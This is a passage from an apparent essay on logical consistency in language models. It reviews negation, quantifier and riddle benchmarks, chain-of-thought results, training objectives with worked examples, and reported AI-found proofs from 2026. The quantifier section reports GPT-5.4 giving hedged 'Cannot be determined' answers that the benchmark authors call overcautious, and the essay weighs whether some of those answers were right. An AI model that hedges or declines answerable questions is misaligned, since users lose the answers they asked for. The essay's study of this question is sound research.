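| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
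| GPT-5.4-mini, high | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

Random errors alone would produce part of the gap between accuracy and consistency. A model that gets each question right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, gets all five right only 86% of the time, which is about GPT-5.4's score. GPT-5.4-mini's errors are too frequent and too concentrated to be explained this way. It made errors in 80 of the 290 families with a contrapositive version and 54 of the 350 with a double negation, but in only 4 of the 300 with a passive version. Moving or adding a "not" caused it much more trouble than new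 words alone, which caused little.

GPT-5.4's errors were more concentrated. Without extra reasoning, it failed 47 families, 25 of them in the nested negation category. One question in this category applies three negations to "cats are mammals", and many people would have to count the negations to answer it. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's consistency in this category rose from 50% to 94%. Just telling it to think step by step did not change its overall consistency.

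Some families contain questions that are not strictly equivalent. In one, the base question is whether an animal that is a mammal must be a dog, and the "negation flip" is whether we can rule out that it is a dog. The answer to both is no, but the second is not the negation of the first. A contrapositive can also require a harder inference. The rain example changes from modus ponens to modus tollens, which infers "not A" from "if A, then B" and "not B". Gu and Chen checked all the questions by hand but did not give them to a separate group of people, so we don't know how consistently a careful person would answer them.

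### "Some" from "all"

High reasoning effort had the opposite effect on the quantifier families, lowering GPT-5.4's consistency from 92% to 20%. The model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions, up from 5 without high reasoning effort. Gu and Chen marked all 119 wrong and call this behavior overcautious hedging. The model's other 131 answers were all correct.

Alternatively, some of the marked answers may have been right. Suppose the premise is "All unicorns are hairy" and the question is "Are some unicorns hairy?" In Aristotle's logic, "all A are B" implies "some A are B", but in modern logic "all A are B" is true when there are no A's, so the conclusion does not follow unless something else guarantees that unicorns exist. If CRTBench contains questions like this, "Cannot be determined" is the correct answer in modern logic. Gu and Chen's paper prints none of its quantifier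 questions, but it describes the inferences that the model declined to make as "universal/existential", which is consistent with this explanation.

The convention matters a good deal in other tests. A recent syllogistic reasoning competition used Aristotle's rule, so a team that relied on a standard theorem prover had to add the missing "some" statements itself (*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, 2026). Zang, Ding and colleagues tested which convention models follow in *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026). Traditional logic accepts 24 forms of syllogism, of which 15 are also valid in modern logic and 9 need the assumption that a class has members. They filled these forms with 200 sets of terms in English and Chinese, making 9,600 syllogisms.

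When the syllogisms in the nine disputed forms used English terms for things that exist, GPT-4o rejected 17% of them, GPT-4.1 rejected 53%, and o3 and GPT-5 rejected all of them. Qwen3-8B rejected 29% when it answered directly and 94% when it reasoned first. The prompt had asked the models to consider whether the terms were empty, which pushes them towards the modern answer. Without that reminder, reasoning still raised Qwen3-8B's rejection rate, from 20% to 66%.

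This makes the explanation plausible for GPT-5.4, but incomplete. The model answered "Cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 base questions, 38 of the double negations and only 5 of the contrapositives. Whichever convention is right, it should apply to all five versions of a question. In at least 19 families, GPT-5.4 declined to answer the base question but answered the contrapositive, and in at least 14 it answered the base question but not the double negation. A mistake in the answer key would change which of these answers were correct, but they would still be inconsistent.

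Excluding the quantifier families would change the comparison between settings, though. GPT-5.4's family consistency would then be 85.7% with no extra reasoning and 97.7% with high effort, slightly above o4-mini's score on the full test.

Zang and colleagues also found an inconsistency that no convention justifies. Gemini 3 Pro rejected 97% of the disputed English syllogisms when the subject was real but 4% when it didn't exist, although the forms were the same. The inference from "all" to "some" fails only when the class is empty.

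People have their own difficulty with empty classes. They tend to hear "Fewer than three circles are red" as implying that some circles are red, although the sentence is also true if none are. Tanaka, Matsuoka and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of the Neglect-Zero Effect in Large Language Models*, adapted an experiment on this habit for six models and found little sign of it in Gemma 3 or GPT-5 nano. Two of the models were sensitive to empty classes, but not in the way people are.

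### Questions with "not"

*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites an older model, Llama 2 70B, that answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. Newer models can still give the same answer after a "not" is added to a question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues inserted negations into questions from six existing datasets, producing questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any city except Madrid is a correct answer. Among questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 40% of the time.

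When a question was negated, models repeated the original answer more often if they had been more confident of it. Logically this is backwards, because someone who is sure that Spain's capital is Madrid is best placed to avoid saying Madrid. Yoon and colleagues looked for the cause inside four open models and found that a negation weakens the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens others that favour a stock alternative, such as "Paris". If this effect is too weak, the model still answers "Madrid". The networks do not seem to use the original answer to work out what to exclude.

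This looks like a learned adjustment of probabilities rather than a rule for "not", and it supports Højer's description. But the questions are very odd, and someone who saw "What is not the capital of Spain?" in a quiz might take it for a misprint and answer "Madrid" too.

Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes at all on a more formal test of negation. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, gave models sets of rules and told them how to interpret "not". Suppose that *a* holds if *b* does, *b* holds unless *c* does, *c* holds unless *d* does, and *d* holds unless *b* does. No assignment of true and false satisfies all these rules. Whether *a* holds therefore depends on the chosen semantics:

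- If *a* must be true in at least one consistent solution, the answer is no, because there are none.
- If *a* must be true in every consistent solution, the answer is yes, for the same reason.
- If statements caught in such a loop count as undefined, *a* is undefined.
- If "not *c*" means that a step-by-step search for *c* has failed, the search never ends.

Across 120 longer sets of rules, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol always answered correctly under all four interpretations. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and interpretation. Each of them also gave inconsistent answers in more than half of the cases where Bao and colleagues changed only the order of the rules. The best models of 2026 can follow a definition of negation through many steps. The Madrid questions instead test whether a model notices an unexpected "not" in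 a sentence it has seen thousands of times without one.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on inferences with "probably", "might" and "must", mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off. For example, "Ann is probably coming" implies that she might be coming, but the reverse does not hold. Each model's score was its accuracy on questions whose answer is yes or on those whose answer is no, whichever was lower, so a model that always says yes scores 0. Random guessing scores 0.5. Only nine models beat 0.5, and the best, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, scored 0.675.

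These scores understate what the better models can do, because some of the expected answers are doubtful. After "Ann might be coming", the expected answers are "no" to "Is it true that Ann is probably coming?" and "yes" to "Is it false that Ann is probably coming?" But "might" leaves both possibilities open, so the "yes" is not justified. If we count only the questions without a negation, Gemma 4 scores 0.977 and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 0.870. Even then, only ten of the 29 models beat 0.5. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 99.7% of the valid inferences and 3% of the invalid ones, so it answered "yes" to nearly everything.

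How a question was negated also had a large effect on accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 78.5% right when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 17.5% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". English speakers often ask "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, and a listener who agrees answers yes. A model that interpreted every such question this way, but otherwise answered as Sonnet 4.6 answers plain questions, would score about 10%. Most of the drop could therefore come from English usage that a good predictor of text should have learned. The drop is still a problem for anyone who relies on the answers, because "not valid" and "invalid" mean the same thing in logic.

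Inconsistency also appears when a model judges its own work. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* repeatedly found models writing a correct proof and then rejecting the same proof when asked to check it. The paper points out that a sincere person who noticed the conflict would soon settle on one verdict.

The tests so far compare only a few statements at a time. *LogiConBench* (Chen, 2026) generates larger sets and computes every consistent way of labelling the statements. On the hardest of its three tasks, the best of 14 leading models gave an exactly correct answer 34% of the time. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* reports that performance drops suddenly when the structure of a logic puzzle changes but its surface statistics stay the same.

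### Earlier tests and a comparison with people

Many people who argue that language models only imitate reasoning still cite three tests from 2023 and 2024. In one of these tests, GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. They tested 25 models, found that accuracy fell on the variants, and suggested that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning.

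Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the same models and found a statistically significant change in accuracy in only 8. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the original problems, and adjusting for this removed the significance in half of those cases. A model that gets 487 × 36 wrong has made an arithmetic error but may still have set up the problem correctly. With only 100 original problems, the test could easily miss a small drop, so the other models may also have been affected. Changing the numbers also creates a new problem with the same structure, rather than an equivalent wording of the old one.

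"Alice in Wonderland" (2024), by Nezhurina and colleagues, gave models the numbers of Alice's brothers and sisters and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is also his sister. Models' accuracy varied widely between versions with different numbers. "OpenThoughts" (2025) tested smaller models trained to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones on related problems. These smaller models did much better than ordinary models, but their accuracy still fluctuated strongly between versions with the same structure.

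*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by the linguist Thomas McCoy and colleagues, relates most closely to the training objective. They reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. One such task is decoding a message in which every letter has been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet, since the method is the same whatever the message says. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's accuracy was 51% when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

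McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the test on o1, OpenAI's first model trained with rewards to reason. It scored 92% on the most likely messages and 47% on the least likely. It did almost equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, such as forming acronyms from the first letters of words (common) or the second letters (rare). However, it needed far more tokens for the rare acronyms, and a gap in accuracy reappeared when the researchers made the sorting and decoding tasks harder. They suggest these differences may arise because o1 favours likely text as it writes, favours chains of thought that lead to likely answers, or both.

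This is good evidence that the objective still affects models after later training, because McCoy and colleagues predicted the effect before looking for it. It is weaker evidence about logic in today's models, because the o1 version they tested dates from September 2024 and a model that can run a few lines of code can decode any message of this kind.

A model can also fail by giving the same answer when the question has changed and needs a different one. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Riddle Riddle* with 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because his horse is named Friday. They changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so the question no longer needed a trick answer. They gave both versions to nine models, without extended reasoning, and to 100 people.

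| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Models repeatedly gave trick answers to riddles that had been altered to have literal ones. Some could continue a riddle almost word for word from its opening, and the better the models had memorised a riddle, the more likely they were to get its altered version wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a partial exception and usually switched to the literal answer. People made the opposite mistake and took real riddles literally. Human answers therefore shouldn't be treated as perfectly logical either, but the two groups fail for different reasons. A person who has never heard the riddle has to solve it, whereas the models often seem to have recalled the answer.

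### Models trained only to predict text

Most of the models in these tests have had post-training, so the scores measure how finished products behave on a particular set of templates. The scores can show which changes of wording are risky, but we need results from base models to learn what the loss itself produces.

ProbCT, a set of tests by Richardson and colleagues, provides some. It uses their method of treating each next token as an acceptable or unacceptable continuation, with an adjusted probability for each. One test takes a word such as "dog" and compares the contexts "A Golden Retriever is a" and "A Golden Retriever is not a". If the word is acceptable with probability p after the first and n after the second, the probability that it is acceptable after exactly one of them is

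p(1 − n) + n(1 − p)

One test computes the probability that exactly one of two statements is true, treating them as independent. A model passes if this exceeds 1/2, which happens only when one statement's probability is above 1/2 and the other's is below it. Another test checks an implication, such as that if "dog" is acceptable after "A Golden Retriever is a", then "mammal" is too. With probabilities p for "dog" and m for "mammal", the implication holds with probability 1 − p(1 − m), and the model passes if this exceeds 3/4, its value when both probabilities are 1/2. The transitivity test adds the premise that every dog is a mammal.

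| Base model | Negation | Implication | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 18.5% | 79.7% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 19.2% | 45.2% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 23.1% | 68.7% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 22.7% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 17.2% | 82.8% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 20.9% | 64.1% | 56.4% |

The models treated a word the same way after "is" and "is not" in about four fifths of the negation examples. Larger models did hardly any better on these examples and did worse on the other two tests.

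The decline with size is partly a result of the scoring. A model that gives "dog" a probability of 0.2 and "mammal" 0.1 passes the implication test, with a score of 0.82, because it gives the premise such a low probability. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.6 fails, with 0.64, although both its probabilities are much closer to the truth. Richardson and colleagues also found that the probability of the specific word rises relative to that of the general one as models get larger. Across the Gemma 3 models, the average probability of the conclusion minus that of the premise fell from +0.17 to −0.24. This is the reporting bias described earlier, since people who write about golden retrievers call them dogs far more often than mammals. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

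A similar explanation may apply to negation. Writers mostly deny things readers might otherwise believe, so "A whale is not a" is more likely to continue with "fish" than with "bicycle". Related words therefore appear after both "is" and "is not", so even a very accurate predictor could fail the test. ProbCT shows that training on text leaves these relations between next-token probabilities largely unenforced, but not how the same models would answer "Is a golden retriever a mammal?"

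Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave a more direct task to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model from 2021, and the newer Qwen3-4B. After ten worked examples, each model had to identify which words in a sentence a "not" applied to. GPT-J was right 57% of the time when copying out those words, 23% when putting brackets around them, and 25% when giving only the last one. Qwen3-4B scored 76%, 70% and 33%. Both scored zero when marking each token with a 0 or a 1. All four answers depend on the same information, although marking every token also requires careful counting.

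Zang and colleagues included base models in their study of "some" and "all". The base version of Qwen3-8B already partly distinguished the forms that modern logic accepts from those it rejects, and reward training made the distinction much sharper. The Gemma and Llama base models scored well on rejecting the nine disputed forms, but mostly because they rejected so many arguments, often including valid ones.

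## Written steps, rewards and explicit logical constraints

Reward training made Qwen3-8B distinguish more sharply between valid and invalid syllogisms by changing the training objective. A chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer, changes only the context. The model still predicts one token at a time, but its input now includes the steps it has already written.

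### Linking facts that never occur together

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but pages about countries rarely mention the climate of the capital. If the model first writes "the capital of France is Paris", it can then predict the climate in the much more familiar context of Paris.

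For three variables A, B and C, the steps amount to the formula

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) · P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the values of B. The formula holds if A tells us nothing about C beyond what B already does.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that written steps help in a simple case. The variables form a chain, each depending on the one before, and the training text shows only neighbouring pairs. The training objective is the usual cross-entropy plus a term that pulls every prediction towards an even split. For neighbours, the best predictor is a compromise between the true probability and the even split. For variables that never occur together, only the added term applies, so the best predictor gives all values equal probability.

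Suppose A, B and C are yes-or-no variables, B agrees with A 90% of the time, and C agrees with B 90% of the time. C then agrees with A 82% of the time. If the added term pulls each learned 0.9 down to 0.86, a model that goes through B gives 0.86² + 0.14², or about 0.76, while a model that answers directly gives 0.5.

The theorem depends on the added term because plain cross-entropy does not determine the direct answer. In practice, trained networks tended to answer with the overall frequency of C rather than its frequency given A.

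The experiments used ten artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables, with a million training samples from each. Written steps improved the networks' estimates for held-out pairs only when each sample showed a cluster of variables that influence one another. Networks that chose their own intermediate variables did about as well as those given the ideal ones. Training on local clusters and then reasoning in steps took far less data than training on all the variables at once. However, the researchers had picked pairs with strong dependencies. If A hardly affects C, the overall frequency of C is already a nearly correct estimate, so steps can improve it only slightly.

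Zhu and colleagues prove that a one-layer model that has learned the links from A to B and from B to C still cannot go directly from A to C. Writing out the step through B lets a model reach C, even if the training text never links A to C. But nothing checks the written steps, so a false link leads to a false conclusion just as easily.

### When writing a proof makes the answer worse

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Boule or Baguette?* that, on some tasks, written steps help less with problems that need many of them, contrary to what one would expect. They built PITA, a set of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Each statement comes with a proof, or a record of a failed search for one, in the proof-checking language Lean. They fine-tuned existing language models to label statements as true or false. One version wrote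 out the proof first and the other answered immediately. They trained both with cross-entropy and no rewards. The training statements had proofs up to the median length, and the test statements had longer ones.

Tong and colleagues call a task deep if its proofs take many steps and broad if it contains many different statements of a given size. The boule in the title is a round loaf, for tasks that are broad and shallow, and the baguette stands for narrow, deep ones. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder, with 7 billion parameters on the pigeonhole task and 32 billion on the others:

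| Task | Direct answer | Proof first | Proof never reached an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds of statement | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
| Statements using only "if … then" | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Is p in a list joined by "or"? | 100% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Pigeonhole problems | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

In a pigeonhole problem, each pigeon may occupy only certain holes, and the task is to decide whether two pigeons must share one. Proofs for these problems can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons and holes. *Boule or Baguette?*, a November 2026 summary from the Kempner Institute, reports an advantage of up to 50 percentage points for direct answers on such long-chain tasks.

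The model that wrote proofs failed to reach an answer on about half of the pigeonhole problems, and Tong and colleagues counted these as errors. These failures explain most but not all of the gap with the direct model. About 72% of the answers it did reach were right, still a lower share than for the direct model.

The proportions of true and false statements also distort the raw scores. Of the "if … then" statements, 99% were true in training but only 14% in the test, which lowers the score of a model that has learned to answer "true". With equal weight on both classes, the direct model scores 59% on these statements and the proof-writing model between 67% and 70%, a much smaller gap than in the raw scores. On the pigeonhole test, always answering "false" would score 87%, but the direct model was not doing that, since it recognised every true statement and 81% of the false ones.

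However, the direct model may have had an easier task than the proof-writing model, which had to reproduce a long search. The 51,000 statements in the pigeonhole set are all rearrangements of the brackets in 36 problems, and moving the brackets never changes the answer. If short and long versions of the same problem fell on either side of the training cutoff, a direct model could recognise the problem and recall its label.

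To look for a more general cause, Tong and colleagues studied a one-layer Transformer on a simpler task, in which symbols form several separate chains and the model must decide whether one symbol leads to another. In the version with written steps, the model lists every symbol in the second symbol's chain before answering. Its final prediction depends on a weighted average of everything in the context, so a longer list dilutes the relevant evidence. Doubling the network's width doubles the length of chain it can handle when it answers directly, but increases that length by only about 40% with written steps. But adding more chains sharply reduces the direct model's accuracy on distances longer than those in training, while the model that lists the symbols keeps its accuracy.

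The pigeonhole failures look more like an inability to stop than an effect of dilution, and Tong and colleagues do not claim that dilution explains them. The models were also imitating a fixed search procedure, including its dead ends, whereas a model trained with rewards can learn to take a shorter route. The result therefore gives more reason for concern about copying long derivations than about today's reasoning models. When the researchers checked the written proofs in Lean, some that ended in the correct label were invalid, so a correct final answer does not show that a chain of thought is a valid proof.

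### Three objectives

Let x be a prompt, y an answer, p the frequencies in existing text, and q the model's probabilities. The reward R(x, y) could be, for example, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. V measures how much the answers to two prompts, x and x′, violate a logical constraint.

| Training | Objective |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | minimise −Σ p(y given x) · ln q(y given x) |
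| Reward for checked answers | maximise J = Σ q(y given x) · R(x, y) |
| Consistency penalty | minimise cross-entropy + λ · V(q after x, q after x′) |

Only the consistency penalty contains a term that compares two contexts. The reward objective differs from cross-entropy in that it averages over what the model writes instead of what people wrote.

The corpus about Rex the dog, in which "an animal" follows 90% of the time and "a cat" 10%, shows what this does. Differentiating the objectives gives the direction in which training moves the score of an answer y:

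- with cross-entropy, in proportion to p(y) − q(y);
- with a reward, in proportion to q(y) · (R(y) − J).

At q = 0.9, cross-entropy no longer changes the probability of "an animal". If that answer earns a reward of 1 and "a cat" earns 0, the average reward J is 0.9, and the gradient of J with respect to the logit for "an animal" is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Training on the reward therefore still raises q, and the gradient vanishes only as q approaches 1.

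The factor q(y) also limits reward training, because a model cannot be rewarded for an answer it never produces. If it writes a valid proof once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 6% chance of containing one. If the rate is one in a billion, there would almost never be a valid proof to reinforce.

Developers often add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the model they started with. The best probability for each answer is then proportional to its starting probability times *e* to the power of R/β. For Rex this gives

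ln(odds after training) = ln(odds before training) + 1/β

With β = 0.5, the right side is 2.2 + 2 = 4.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.985. In this toy case, the final log-odds split exactly into a contribution from pretraining (2.2) and one from the reward (2).

The checker determines what a reward enforces. If it checks only the final answer, a bad argument that ends correctly gets the same reward as a good one, and a guess on a true-or-false question is rewarded half the time. If it accepts only complete Lean proofs, every step must be valid. Even then, the reward would not make the model treat two wordings of a problem alike, because it scores each attempt separately. Better reasoning can still improve consistency as a side effect, as it did for GPT-5.4-mini in Gu and Chen's test.

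### A penalty for one implication

Let u be the model's degree of belief that Rex is a dog and v its degree of belief that Rex is an animal. The first statement entails the second, so coherence requires u ≤ v. A simple penalty is

V = max(0, u − v)

Suppose the corpus reflects reporting bias, and "yes" follows the question about the dog 90% of the time but the question about the animal only 60% of the time. Minimising cross-entropy plus λV, with the two questions equally common and their losses added, gives these results:

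| λ | "Rex is a dog" | "Rex is an animal" | Extra cross-entropy per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.014 nats |
| 0.8 or more | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.063 nats |

From λ = 0.8 onwards, the answers are coherent but the model predicts less well. The answers are not clearly better, because if Rex is a dog, the model has become more accurate about whether he is an animal but less accurate about whether he is a dog. The logical constraint rules out only the inconsistent combination of beliefs and doesn't determine which belief to change.

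A common alternative, known as semantic loss, takes minus the logarithm of the probability that the constraint holds, treating the two statements as independent:

V = −ln(1 − u(1 − v))

Richardson and colleagues' implication test is based on this expression. When u = 0.9 and v = 0.6, it raises the score for "animal" six times as strongly as it lowers the score for "dog". When u = 0.6 and v = 0.1, it lowers the score for "dog" four times as strongly as it raises the score for "animal". A model can therefore satisfy the rule by assigning the premise a low probability.

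The independence assumption causes a further problem. If u and v are both 0.5, they are coherent, and they would also be correct for two wordings of one sentence about a coin toss. The simpler penalty is zero in this case, but semantic loss is still 0.29 nats and pushes the model towards unjustified certainty.

Each penalty applies only to the pairs included in training. A million sentences form about a trillion ordered pairs, so developers have to train on a sample and rely on the shared weights to carry the constraint over to the rest.

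### Training on a model's own deductions

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) make a complaint very close to Højer's in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. They write that standard objectives raise the probability of statements in the training data but not necessarily that of their logical consequences. Their method keeps cross-entropy but changes the training text. The model takes a seed statement, such as a claim about where country music began, and writes statements that the seed implies or contradicts. It then estimates how likely each one is to be true. A program picks the most probable set of true/false labels that respects all the implications and contradictions, and the model trains on the result.

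Suppose the model gives a seed statement a probability of 0.6 and a statement that the seed implies a probability of 0.1. Labeled separately, the seed would be "true" and the implication "false". That combination has a joint probability of 0.54, but the rule excludes it. Of the remaining combinations, "both false" has a probability of 0.36, "both true" 0.06, and "seed false, implication true" 0.04, so the procedure labels the seed false even though the model gave it a probability above one half. Here the constraint affects the labels instead of adding a term to the loss.

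Akyürek and colleagues prove that a model can learn from its own output if the related answers it generates are right often enough and a right one helps enough with the question at hand. For instance, if the related answers are right 80% of the time, seeing a right one has to raise the model's chance of answering the question correctly from 50% to at least 62.5%.

On Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, the method raised accuracy at judging factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5% without any outside labels. Much of that gain had little to do with deduction, because training only on the model's own seed statements gave 80.0%, and the full method's lead over that was not statistically significant. Adding the implications and contradictions without the consistency check gave 77.5%, 6 points below the full method, so the check mattered and unchecked deductions were no help beyond the seeds.

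Akyürek and colleagues tested logic more directly, using pairs of claims with opposite truth values, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The share of pairs in which the model called both claims true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. But the published accuracies imply that the share in which it called both false rose from 18.4% to 27.6%, so part of that drop came from the model answering "false" more often. The share in which it judged both claims correctly still rose, from 36.8% to 49.6%.

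The method helped most with the consequences of new facts. If a country gets a new prime minister, for example, the answer to a question about the prime minister's spouse should change too. After training on ten new facts, the model answered 0.7% of such questions correctly with ordinary fine-tuning and 41.7% with the best version of the new method. With 1,000 new facts, ordinary fine-tuning reached 4.1% and the best version of the new method reached 15.4%.

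It also weakened the reversal curse. When the training sentences named a celebrity's parent, accuracy on the reverse question rose from 2.2% to 48.3%, while accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. For descriptions of people, reverse accuracy stayed below 16%. The prompt that produced the implications was not designed to elicit reversals, so they included a reversal only if the model happened to deduce it.

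### Equivalent sentences and built-in symmetry

If a developer knows in advance which rewordings preserve meaning, the model doesn't have to deduce it. The developer can, for example, use augmentation, which means adding a reworded copy of each training text. Suppose one wording of a question occurs 1,000 times, with the answer "yes" 900 times, and another occurs 10 times, with "yes" 5 times. A model that matches these frequencies exactly gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after the first wording and 0.5 after the second. If the developer copies every example into the other wording, both wordings occur 1,010 times with 905 "yes" answers, and an exact match gives 0.896 after either. Cross-entropy still doesn't compare the two contexts, but a model that matches the data now treats them alike because their answer frequencies are the same.

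The copies have to include the kind of change the model is meant to handle. Paraphrases that kept the original order did not fix the reversal curse. Reversed copies helped, but they could confuse a model about relations that hold in only one direction.

Covering every wording also takes a lot of training text, because a text of ten sentences with two wordings each has 1,024 versions. A model trained on all of them will write "It is not the case that it is not raining" as readily as "It is raining", though few users would want the longer wording.

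The other option is to build the symmetry into the way the model computes its answer. The simplest method is to ask the question in both wordings and average the probabilities. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 in one wording and 0.3 in the other, the averaged system gives it 0.6 in both. Transformation invariance then holds exactly for that pair, whatever the weights are. The average loss also falls, from 0.65 to 0.51 nats, because the logarithmic loss at 0.3 is large. But answering each question takes twice as much computation, and with a threshold of one half, the system is right with little confidence.

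Tong and colleagues' one-layer Transformer has a symmetry of this kind in its architecture. It receives no information about token positions, so the order of the tokens before the last one doesn't affect its output. They prove that when the whole chain is written out, every test question about distant symbols can be rearranged into a training question about nearby ones. The model processes both as the same question, so if it is perfect on the training questions, it must also be perfect on the test questions, which cross-entropy alone could not guarantee.

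The same insensitivity to order prevents the model from making some distinctions. In a chain from A to E, the question whether C leads to D produces the sequence C, D, A, B, C, E, and the question whether C leads to B produces C, B, A, C, D, E. Both sequences contain the same symbols and end in E, so the model has to give the same answer to both, although C leads to D and not to B. Tong and colleagues' tests did not reveal this problem because all their false examples paired symbols from different chains. Designers who build a symmetry into a model therefore need to be sure that the logic of the task has the same symmetry.

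### The proofs of October 2026

In autumn 2026, systems that combine written steps with reward training and outside checking produced long chains of inference that no human had found. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very strongly only for a short time, so they focus much less at a typical moment than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and the new proof covers all dimensions. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that the key was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a version in Lean the next day.

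The other result is about logic. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold together, where each condition requires at least one of three simple statements to be true or false as specified. With n statements in total, trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Cook (2026) summarises it in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, held that the time needed in the worst case is exponential. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists, and Anthropic has formalised the result in Lean. Checking whether a set of beliefs contains a contradiction is a problem of the same type. A language model has therefore found a faster way, at least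 in theory, to do a kind of check that its own training never applied to it.

Lean guarantees that a proof follows from its axioms and definitions, regardless of who or what wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim and work out what the proof means. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes how outside experts are organising groups to understand them.

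Lean can check a proof, but something else has to find it. According to Anthropic, an internal research model found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. A base model that just continued the text could hardly have done this. If it made an average of one uncorrected mistake per million tokens, its chance of producing 14 million without any would be less than one in a million. The research model must have abandoned bad ideas and corrected mistakes. Anthropic also describes the search behind another result, a new lower bound connected with the Riemann zeta function. An employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and it tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands on a computer.

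Published proofs seldom include failed attempts, so a model trained on ordinary text gets little practice in recovering from them. Training with rewards for checked answers provides that practice, because an attempt that goes wrong and recovers is still rewarded. A model could also learn this skill through cross-entropy training on text that includes failed attempts. Tong and colleagues put dead ends into their training proofs because earlier research had found that doing so substantially improves a model's success at proving theorems.

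Pretraining supplied the starting point for the search. The 3-SAT paper's 92 references range from the complexity of algorithms to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, and a model presumably learns how such distant subjects connect mainly by predicting text about them. Reward training also needs a model that already produces good steps sometimes, and a lower pretraining loss probably makes them more frequent. But models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability, as GPT-4o and o3 do, so the loss cannot fully explain what a model can do.

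For Rex, we could split the credit into 2.2 and 2. Nobody outside the companies can do this for the October results, because the models are internal and Anthropic's statement about how the algorithm arose covers the tokens and the human input but not the training. It would help to see how far the base model gets on the same problem with the same number of tokens and the same access to Lean, but no reward training.

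## Whether statistical prediction can be reasoning

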